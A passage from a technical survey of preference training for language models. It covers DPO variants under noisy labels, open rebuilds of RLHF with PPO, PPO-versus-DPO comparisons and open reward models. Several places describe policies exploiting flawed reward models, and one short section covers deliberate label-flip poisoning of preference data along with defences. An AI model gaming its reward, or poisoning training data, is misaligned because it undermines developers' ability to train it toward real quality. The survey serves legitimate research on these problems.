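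The DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, whereas IPO sets a target for the margin. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so a margin of 6 is slightly too large. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model, and it showed little or no over-optimization with 6.9-billion-parameter models.

Pipano and colleagues tested longer training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also with Reddit summaries. They included χPO, an earlier method that penalizes distance from the reference model more strongly. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training.

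| Epochs | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage, but its summaries were barely better than the original model's. The run used a $\beta$ of 0.01, which allows a lot of drift. Zephyr, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, improved over three epochs, so no fixed number of epochs is safe for every run.

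### Wrong labels

A preference pair with swapped labels trains the policy to prefer the worse answer, and DPO gives such pairs more influence as training goes on. If the policy has learned a preference well enough that $\beta$ times the margin is 2 on a correctly labelled pair, the gradient weight on that pair is 0.12. A similar pair with swapped labels gets a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much.

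*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested how wrong labels affect DPO by flipping a growing share of UltraFeedback's preference labels and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two epochs. DPO's win rate against a model trained with DPO on clean labels fell from 50.0% with no labels flipped to 34.5% with the most flipped. A robust variant, PLC-DPO, stayed at about 54% at every level of flipping. After only one epoch, PLC-DPO's win rate also fell, from 48.5% to 32.6%, so its advantage depends on how long training lasts.

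Conservative DPO is the simplest remedy. It assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)$$

This loss is lowest when the policy's implied preference for the chosen answer is $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the margin at that point is about 22, and training reduces any larger margin. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the second term instead of adding it and divides the result by $1-2\varepsilon$. If labels flip at random, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports significantly better win rates for rDPO than for DPO or conservative DPO on noisy data.

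Both methods need an estimate of $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the usual range. Agreement between labellers offers a rough check on that range. If two labellers make independent errors at the same rate, the 73% agreement at OpenAI implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time.

Real errors are rarely that random, since people make more of them on close or confusing pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. Its method, FA-DPO, did better than conservative DPO and rDPO at every noise level tested, while DPO and SimPO degraded most. To handle systematic bias, *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the scores of an explicit reward model. This method did about as well as DPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data.

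Someone might also flip labels deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, which are those whose two answers differ most in the model's features. Razin and colleagues' filter tends to keep these pairs, so defending against attacks may increase displacement.

Noise can also build up when researchers run DPO in rounds and use each round's policy as the next reference model. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) flipped 10% of the labels and found that the win rate peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They got better results by merging the weights of earlier policies into the reference model.

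### What to log during a run

| Quantity | Warning sign | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | well above 0.693 | lower the learning rate |
| Chosen reward divided by $\beta$ | a steep fall that continues | remove pairs with very similar answers, or add an SFT term |
| Refusals of harmful requests | a fall | pair refusals with answers that comply |
| Average length of sampled answers | far above the length of the chosen answers | add a length penalty |
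| KL divergence on sampled answers | rises while the win rate stalls or falls | stop earlier, raise $\beta$ or try IPO |
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | rises on training pairs but falls on held-out ones | read the pairs with the highest loss, then try conservative DPO or rDPO |

DPO already computes the numbers needed for the first two quantities and the ranking of training pairs. The others need held-out pairs or sampled answers. Because quality can peak within the first quarter of an epoch, it makes sense to save and test a checkpoint about every tenth of an epoch at first. Park and colleagues used 256 prompts for each test. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a small dip between two checkpoints is not a reason to stop training.

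## Rebuilding reinforcement learning from human feedback in the open

DPO let small groups do preference training without PPO. But anyone studying the method behind InstructGPT still needed a working implementation, and OpenAI had published code only for earlier research, such as its work on text summarization. Between late 2022 and 2024, several teams wrote open versions of the full pipeline. Few of these teams were purely academic, and company engineers worked on most of the projects.

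### The first libraries

Researchers at Ai2, the University of Washington and the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS built RL4LMs, which trains models such as GPT-2 and T5 with PPO and similar algorithms (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*). They tested it on seven tasks, including summarization and translation. The reward was mostly an automatic measure, such as a sentiment classifier's score or the overlap with a reference text.

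The researchers suspected that PPO is unstable on text because the policy chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Their variant, NLPO, therefore limits the choice to the most probable tokens during training. A model with 220 million parameters, trained with SFT and then NLPO, beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained with supervision alone. RL4LMs showed that reinforcement learning could improve small language models on narrow tasks, but the team did not try to build a general assistant.

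TRL began as Leandro von Werra's small reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 experiments, and Hugging Face later expanded it. TRL inspired CarperAI, an open research group, to build trlX, a library for larger models. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) lists affiliations including Georgia Tech, the company Stability AI and the nonprofit EleutherAI.

To save memory, trlX can freeze the lower layers of the policy and share them with the reference and value models, so that only the upper layers need separate copies. On a simple sentiment task, freezing about half the layers did not lower the highest reward, and it saved nearly 50% of the memory for larger models. With LoRA and other savings, the memory needed for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J fell by up to 75%.

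Havrilla and colleagues then repeated two well-known experiments with public preference data, OpenAI's on summaries and Anthropic's on helpful dialogue. Human annotators compared each PPO model with an SFT model of the same size. On summaries, they preferred the PPO models with about 6 and 20 billion parameters more than 70% of the time. On dialogue, they preferred the PPO model at least 60% of the time at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. If training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, the policy exploited the reward model, so the team stopped runs early.

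OpenAI had noticed that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard benchmarks. Havrilla and colleagues found that SFT caused most of this kind of decline in their dialogue experiment. A 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 15.1% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, before any fine-tuning, 2.7% after SFT, and 3.0% after SFT and PPO. When the team applied PPO directly to the base model, it scored 14.9%.

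### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization results

The most thoroughly documented rebuild is *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase. They chose to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 experiment on summarizing Reddit posts because summaries are short, which makes training faster. Summaries are also fairly easy to judge, since a bad one usually misses the main points or invents facts, while 800 lines of generated code take much longer to check.

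Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each went through SFT on 116,722 posts with human-written summaries, reward model training on 92,858 preference pairs, and PPO on a million sampled summaries. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at each stage, but Huang's team used 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout. They ran everything with four random seeds and published all the runs, including the failed ones. Even on machines with eight H100 GPUs, they had to move the reference and reward models out of GPU memory to run PPO on the largest model.

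OpenAI had found that larger models do better at each stage, and the rebuild reproduced this. The reward models predicted human choices on held-out pairs with 63%, 67% and 69% accuracy, from the smallest to the largest. GPT-3.5 preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger PPO models also beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the SFT models, but they still won when the researchers compared summaries of similar length. Larger policies were trained with larger reward models, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of a larger policy from that of a better reward model.

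Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs had a higher total reward than the other runs of that size, even after the KL penalty, but their summaries won less than 20% of comparisons and ran whole sentences together without spaces. A team with only one run per size could have concluded, depending on the run, that PPO works well on small models or that it doesn't work at all.

### Four details that can break a run

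Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details. Four of them show how a small choice in the code can ruin a run without causing an error message.

A language model learns to produce a special end token when it should stop. Training software also pads short examples so that all examples in a batch have the same length, and the loss excludes this padding. Many programmers save effort by using the end token as padding, but the loss then excludes the real end token too, and the model never learns to stop. CarperAI's early summarization code, which Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF* walks through, used the end token as padding in its reward model.

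A reward model outputs a number at every token, but training only adjusts the number at the end token, so only that number is a valid score. In one example, the numbers are −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end token, so the score is 0.65. The software finds the score by looking one place before the first padding token. If the end token also serves as padding, this rule instead returns the number at the last token of the text.

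**Switching off dropout.** Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which often helps against overfitting. But PPO depends on the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy generated it. Before the first update, this ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout, the same policy might give a token a probability of 0.50 on one pass and 0.62 on the next, a ratio of 1.24. This is outside PPO's usual 20% limit, so the token may contribute nothing to the update even though the policy hasn't changed. The same randomness makes the KL penalty unreliable.

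An answer without an end token has no valid reward. Huang and colleagues sampled 53 tokens per summary, cut each summary at its end token and gave any summary without one a fixed score of −1. They inferred this rule from OpenAI's code and the behaviour of its released model. The rule gives every summary a defined score, and it discourages rambling if finished summaries usually score above −1, which isn't guaranteed. The team shifted its reward models so that human-written summaries score 0 on average, but in one example a finished summary from an SFT model scored −3.4, so leaving it unfinished would have scored higher. The team's trained models still learned to end their summaries.

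### How PPO-max stabilizes training

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF for assistants instead of for summarization. The Fudan University researchers and their ByteDance co-authors used models with 7 billion parameters and machines with eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs.

With ordinary PPO, the reward rose and the training loss converged, but neither people nor GPT-4 rated the answers as better. The policy had settled on a few patterns that scored well. Three other measurements revealed the problem: answers grew longer, the policy's next-word predictions became more certain, and the KL divergence from the SFT model rose.

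The researchers then tested known stabilizing tricks and combined the best into a version they call PPO-max. One change is to normalize and clip the reward:

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{r-\bar r}{s},\,-\delta,\,\delta\Big)$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of past rewards, and $\delta$ is the largest value allowed. If past rewards average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a reward of 8 becomes 4, which clipping reduces to 1 if $\delta = 1$. A single answer that fools the reward model therefore has less influence on the update.

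Clipping alone only delayed the collapse. Long runs also needed a direct constraint on the policy, and a KL penalty on each token worked best. A bonus for varied output could also help, but it was very sensitive to its settings. PPO-max also trains the value model alone before updating the policy, because early updates based on poor value predictions push the policy in inconsistent directions. It mixes in some pretraining text to limit the loss of knowledge, and clips the gradients and the value model's loss.

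PPO-max ran for 10,000 steps without collapsing. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, annotators preferred the PPO-max model's answers 62% of the time and the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's 5%, with ties making up the rest. On helpfulness the gap was smaller, at 44% to 30%. When GPT-4 compared the English models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, the SFT model lost 45% of the time and the PPO-max model lost 24%. Zheng and colleagues say they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

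The open projects produced conflicting results about which tricks matter. Havrilla and colleagues found that dividing rewards by their running standard deviation helped significantly, but Zheng and colleagues saw no benefit from this step alone. PPO without SFT failed badly at Fudan but worked in trlX for models with 6.9 and 20 billion parameters. The projects used different base models, data and reward models, so a recipe that works in one setting needs to be tested in another.

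### Running PPO on larger models

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *OpenRLHF*, focused on speed. Their team included engineers from ByteDance, Tencent, NetEase and Alibaba. They found that generating answers took about 80% of the time when running PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Earlier libraries kept all four models (policy, value, reference and reward) on the same GPUs, which left little memory for generating many answers at once. OpenRLHF can place the models on separate GPUs and uses vLLM, a fast program for generating text. In the 7-billion-parameter test, the policy and value models had four GPUs each, the reference and reward models two each, and text generation the remaining four.

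The table compares OpenRLHF with a tuned version of Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, using A800 GPUs. The times are for training on 1,024 prompts.

| Model size | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 16 | 855 s | 471 s |
| 13 billion | 32 | 1,529 s | 609 s |
| 34 billion | 32 | 3,635 s | 1,526 s |
| 70 billion | 32 | 10,407 s | 4,489 s |

At OpenRLHF's speed, one pass through 80,000 prompts with the smallest model would take about 10 hours, or 160 GPU-hours. Zephyr's training runs took 32 to 64 GPU-hours. PPO still took more compute than DPO, but a university with access to a shared cluster could now run it. Hu and colleagues also list four RTX 4090 cards as a supported setup for PPO with a 7-billion-parameter model. Those cards have 96 gigabytes of memory in total, less than half of what Santacroce and colleagues had estimated for full PPO at this size.

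The evidence on quality is more limited. The team trained one 7-billion-parameter model on public preference data, and GPT-4 preferred its responses to the SFT model's on 63.5% of 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The team used the 70-billion-parameter runs only to measure speed.

### What the rebuilds did not attempt

Most of these projects reused preference labels that OpenAI, Anthropic or public websites had already collected. Zheng and colleagues hired professional annotators to label 39,000 Chinese pairs, and AlpacaFarm's PPO code came with experiments on new human labels. But none of the five projects reproduced the routine Anthropic had described in 2022, in which people compared answers from the latest models and the company retrained about weekly on the new labels. They also lacked a stream of real customer prompts like OpenAI's.

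The open rebuilds showed that PPO works outside the large labs, both for summarization and for training medium-sized assistants, and that many earlier failures could have come from the code. They also let researchers tune PPO properly and compare it with DPO. They could not show how a company's full pipeline behaves after several rounds of fresh data.

### From PPO to verifiable rewards

In 2025 and 2026, much open work on reinforcement learning moved to tasks with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running software tests. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average, which replaces the value model's prediction. Because a program scores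 the answers, the reward model is unnecessary too, so this setup needs only two of PPO's four models.

This change left some of the PPO code out of date. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* explains that generating answers during training matters again, but the rest of the process no longer matches what PPO libraries were designed around. TRL adapted, and its description now lists GRPO instead of PPO among its main methods, alongside SFT and DPO. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and Hugging Face reports about 3 million downloads a month and more than 130,000 public models trained with the library.

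trlX did not make the same transition. CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the project's code page, lists only PPO and one offline method. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, compare 14 training frameworks and find tools for managing programmatic checkers in eight of them, including TRL but not trlX or OpenRLHF.

Some of the old engineering problems remain. Newer frameworks often use one program to generate answers and another to train the policy, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio between old and new probabilities is then wrong before any learning takes place, as it was with dropout. All 14 frameworks that Zhang and colleagues compared include some way to control such mismatches.

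## Comparing DPO with PPO on equal terms

Working open code let researchers test PPO more fairly than the original DPO experiments had, where the PPO runs fell well short of their optimum. PPO beat DPO in two thorough comparisons from 2024, by a large margin in one and a small margin in the other, so it matters what each team held constant.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison starts both methods from the same model, and the choice of that model can strongly affect the result. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University trained a 13-billion-parameter code model on programming problems in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* When training started from the pretrained model, DPO solved 0.24% of the problems and PPO solved 13.8%. When it started from an SFT version, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO solved 15.1%, which narrowed the gap from more than 13 percentage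 points to about two.

Both methods should also use the same preference pairs, although PPO then trains the policy on many new answers without extra human labels. PPO can use prompts that nobody has labelled, and researchers who allow this should say so. For two methods that both need a reward model, *DDO-RM* (2026) recommends using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated answers.

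Equal tuning is harder to define because PPO has more settings than DPO and so needs more trial runs to be tuned as well. Small differences in code also affect the comparison. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) warns that differences in prompts, rewards and engineering often obscure the effect of the reinforcement learning algorithm.

Finally, PPO uses far more GPU time than DPO on the same data, so with equal GPU time, a group using DPO can do several extra runs. A small group mostly cares about how the methods compare at equal GPU time, but neither of the 2024 studies tested this.

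### A theorem and its three-answer example

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse is false. The first claim follows from the DPO derivation. If a reward model fits the preference data as well as possible, the implicit reward of its optimal policy fits the data equally well, so the policy has the lowest possible DPO loss.

The paper's example for the second half has one prompt and three possible answers. In its only preference pair, answer 1 is preferred to answer 2.

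| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. This is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a$ is positive, however the policy divides probability between answers 1 and 3. DPO can therefore put 0.9 on answer 3, even though the reference model never gives it. PPO's optimal policy gives answer 3 zero probability because it only rescales the reference model's probabilities.

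The example depends on that exact zero, but a real language model gives every answer some probability. Suppose the reference model gives answer 3 a probability of one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's optimal policy would also make answer 3 nine times as probable as answer 1 if the reward model scored answer 3 about 1.5 points higher than answer 1. Nothing in the data prevents that mistake, since the single pair doesn't include answer 3. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and the best policy is attainable.

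The example also describes which policies have the lowest loss, but training may never reach most of them. If the policy had a separate adjustable score for each answer, DPO's gradient would not change the score of answer 3, and nearly all the probability would go to answer 1. In a real network the answers share parameters, so probability can shift to answers outside the data, as it does in likelihood displacement.

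Xu and colleagues trained tiny networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each. One answer was missing from the preference data, yet DPO raised its probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model made similar mistakes, but the KL penalty kept the policy from exploiting them. PPO measures this penalty on the policy's own samples, which offline DPO never draws. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses that difference to establish a formal separation between the two kinds of method.

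Zeng, Viano and colleagues go further in their October 2026 tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. They repeat the three-answer example and conclude that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most out of a language model. One of them, Stefano Ermon, also co-wrote the DPO paper. The example alone doesn't establish that conclusion, so the case for PPO has to come from experiments.

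### Dialogue and code at Tsinghua

For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 compared the answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Human raters preferred PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29% of the time.

The researchers also tried iterative DPO, in which the policy writes new answers each round and a reward model labels them. This narrowed PPO's lead to 36 wins against 28 with GPT-4 as the judge, and to 38% against 33% with human raters. GPT-4 judged only 100 prompts, so its preference for PPO over either version of DPO could be chance, though it agrees with the human ratings.

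On a safety dataset, the gap was much larger at first. The DPO model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time, against 99.5% for the PPO model. Most of the gap came from a mismatch between the SFT model and the preference data. After extra SFT on safe answers, DPO reached 71.8%. Removing pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe raised this to 95.8%, and iterative DPO reached 99.9%. PPO's answers were still clearly more helpful. But PPO was also sensitive to the data, and after the same filtering its model often refused to answer.

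The strongest results for PPO are on code. The table shows the share of problems solved by a model with 34 billion parameters. On APPS, the model had five attempts per problem. On CodeContests, it wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that had gone through the public tests.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
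| DPO | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

These PPO scores took work. Xu and colleagues began with an ordinary version of PPO that made the model much worse than SFT on APPS, then added three changes one after another:

| PPO version | Dialogue reward score | APPS, introductory |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
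| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With large batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Advantage normalization rescales the gaps between actual and predicted rewards within each batch, so that a few extreme rewards don't dominate an update. Large batches (512 answers by default) average out more noise. The moving reference model slowly follows the policy, which lets the policy move further from the SFT model than a frozen reference would. All three changes mattered far more for code than for dialogue, and on APPS the baseline without them did badly enough to suggest that PPO doesn't work.

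The researchers tuned DPO less thoroughly than PPO. They used a single learning rate, tuned the batch size and tried a few values of $\beta$. On code, they trained DPO for one epoch because results got worse with more training, while they ran PPO for 16 epochs and kept the best checkpoint. The DPO model that scored zero on CodeContests wrote meaningless fragments, so its score looks more like the result of a failed run than a measurement of what DPO can do. PPO also had more information, since it could run the tests on every new program, while plain DPO learned from a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

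The iterative DPO result on APPS is better evidence against DPO, because iterative DPO also used test results on the model's own programs and still scored below SFT. PPO's advantage did not hold at every model size. With 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, while SFT solved 30.0%.

### The same data at 13 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods more evenly. They started both from the Tülu 2 SFT model and used the same preference pairs and prompts, with at most 60,908 pairs per dataset. For DPO, they tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates in pilot runs. For PPO, they tried four strengths of the KL penalty, several batch sizes and up to three epochs.

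The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's. StackExchange consists of answers from question-and-answer sites, ranked by votes.

| Training data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
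| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, so its lead is probably real, but the results for individual skills are less consistent. Almost all of its safety lead comes from Chatbot Arena, where training on the votes lowered the safety score under both methods, but less under PPO. Without that dataset, DPO would be slightly ahead on safety. Much of the coding lead comes from StackExchange and Nectar, where DPO lowered the SFT model's score and PPO raised it a little. PPO may therefore be less affected by poor data. With UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO even led in truthfulness.

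PPO also led in reasoning, by 1.3 points on average. This may be because its models were far more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step without being shown examples.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. Switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised DPO's average score by 6.3 points, nine times PPO's mean lead over DPO. DPO trained on UltraFeedback also beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets.

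Extra prompts gave PPO little general benefit. Adding unlabelled mathematics and coding prompts changed its average from 62.2 to 61.9. Extra prompts did help when they targeted one skill and the reward model was strong. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised accuracy on that benchmark from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. But on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the mixed prompts lowered PPO's average from 65.8 to 58.9, below both the SFT model's 61.3 and DPO's 64.1.

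PPO was also much slower. A PPO run on UltraFeedback took three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. A DPO run took nine hours on the same number of chips or fewer, so PPO used at least eight times as much computing even without the reward model. Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's time. Using larger batches for this step cut one run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, close to DPO's 61.0. The 60-hour run used the same setup as the run in the table that scored 62.2, so differences of half a point may be variation between runs.

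### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their training answers come from, and later studies separated the two effects. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta and New York University compared DPO with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model. When both methods trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on answers it generated during training, DPO scored 58.7% on 500 mathematics problems and GRPO scored 58.1%. Offline DPO, which used answers generated beforehand, scored 53.7%. In a length-controlled chat test judged by GPT-4o, the win rates were 62.8% for online DPO, 59.1% for GRPO and 39.4% for offline DPO. Much of the advantage that earlier studies found for PPO may therefore come from fresh answers rather than its loss. These experiments used only one base model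 and required at least 40 H200 GPUs.

Swamy and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout with the same settings and number of updates. The reward model that labelled the freshly generated answers was trained on the same preference data as the offline DPO model. Training on fresh answers still gave better results than offline DPO, and nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no further improvement.

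Offline training has performed as well as online training in some projects. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model with 11 billion parameters. The team trained its own Polish reward model and found that PPO brought no improvement over DPO, so it chose a DPO variant that penalizes likelihood displacement. This is one team's result, and a weak reward model or too little tuning could also explain it.

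Web research is a harder test because the model has to search and read pages over many steps. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with SFT and DPO on recorded searches. The agent scored 26.6 on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese search benchmark, against 25.5 for WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning. WebExplorer-8B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning but is the same size as the OffSeeker agent, did better than it on three of six benchmarks and worse on the other three.

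These agents learned from different data, so the scores are weak evidence about the training method alone. Most of OffSeeker's performance also came from SFT, which had already brought it to 24.2 on BrowseComp-ZH. In the same paper, the score of WebSailor-v2, a larger agent, rose from 28.3 before reinforcement learning to 44.1 after it. OffSeeker does show that a group can build a competitive agent without paying for live searches during training. In a trial with GRPO, 50 training steps cost Zhou and colleagues about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

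### If a group can afford only one method

For a general chat model, DPO is the better choice for a group with a small budget. PPO is expected to score around a point higher on a broad set of benchmarks, but the same compute would cover about eight DPO runs, which the group could use to compare datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept DPO fixed, compared open datasets and assembled a smaller mixture that outperformed larger individual datasets. The group should also make sure that its SFT model has seen answers like those in the preference data, since DPO's performance drops more than PPO's when the model hasn't.

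Code is the main exception. If software can test the answers and the group has enough GPUs to generate many of them, the Tsinghua results favour PPO, at least for larger models. For mathematics, online DPO did as well as GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, so a group that already has a DPO pipeline can try generating new answers during training before it switches algorithms.

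## Building and testing open reward models

PPO and best-of-N sampling both need a reward model, and so does DPO when a group wants to label answers its policy has just generated. A small group can train or download a reward model fairly easily, but predicting whether it will lead to a better policy is much harder.

### Training a reward model

Researchers usually build a reward model by adapting a copy of their SFT model to output a score and training it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Most stop after one epoch to avoid overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that this is sometimes too early. They trained reward models with 18 combinations of starting model and data, and in eight of them the best run lasted two epochs.

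A reward model keeps many strengths of the model it starts from. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct judged mathematics better than ones built on Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Whatever the starting model, combining the Tülu 3 and Skywork preference data gave a higher average score than using either alone.

### The main open reward models

PairRM, which Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin released in 2023, has only 400 million parameters. It takes two answers together and predicts which is better, so comparing every pair among 16 answers requires 120 predictions, while an ordinary reward model needs 16 scores. UltraRM, from the Tsinghua team behind UltraFeedback, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on that dataset and older human preference data. Starling-RM, from UC Berkeley, was trained on Nectar and comes in versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters.

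ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model from the RLHFlow project, predicts 19 separate scores for each answer, and a small additional network weights them according to the context. For example, the network could give correctness more weight for a mathematics question than for a poem.

Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, concentrated on selecting data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reduced about 378,000 public preference pairs to about 80,000. They also tried several alternatives to the Bradley-Terry loss, but the original loss did best. ArmoRM had picked the better answer in nearly three quarters of the final pairs, so the Skywork models probably inherited some of its preferences.

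*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the next series, for which the team gathered 40 million pairs. Human annotators labelled a small set with the help of search engines and other tools, and language models labelled more pairs using similar human-labelled ones as examples. In each of eight rounds, the team looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong and had language models label them. Later filtering and labelling were automated. The team trained on 26 million of the pairs. Its 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

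A group with a DPO-trained policy also has a reward model of sorts, because it can use the implicit reward to compare answers. Computing that reward requires the reference model as well, and some developers release only the final model.

### RewardBench

Researchers used to test reward models on held-out pairs from old preference datasets, where annotator disagreement limits accuracy to 60–70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, in which most pairs have a clear reason to prefer one answer. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and passes if the chosen one scores higher, so random guessing gives 50%.

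The benchmark has 2,985 trios in four categories. Chat mostly pairs answers of clearly different quality. Chat Hard includes well-written answers to a slightly different question. Safety tests whether the reward model prefers refusals when requests are dangerous and real answers when requests are harmless but contain alarming words. Reasoning pairs correct mathematics and code with faulty versions, and the two versions of a program often differ by only a token or two. Old preference test sets form a fifth category with half the weight of the others.

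| Model | Type | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Old test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | reward model | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Starling-RM 34B | reward model | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | LLM judge | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
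| Zephyr 7B alpha | DPO | 73.4 | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 |

Most good models do well on Chat, but many fail on Chat Hard. In one part of Chat Hard, the rejected answer responds to a similar prompt instead of the one given. Starling-RM 34B picked the correct answer only 31.3% of the time on that part, well below the 50% expected by chance.

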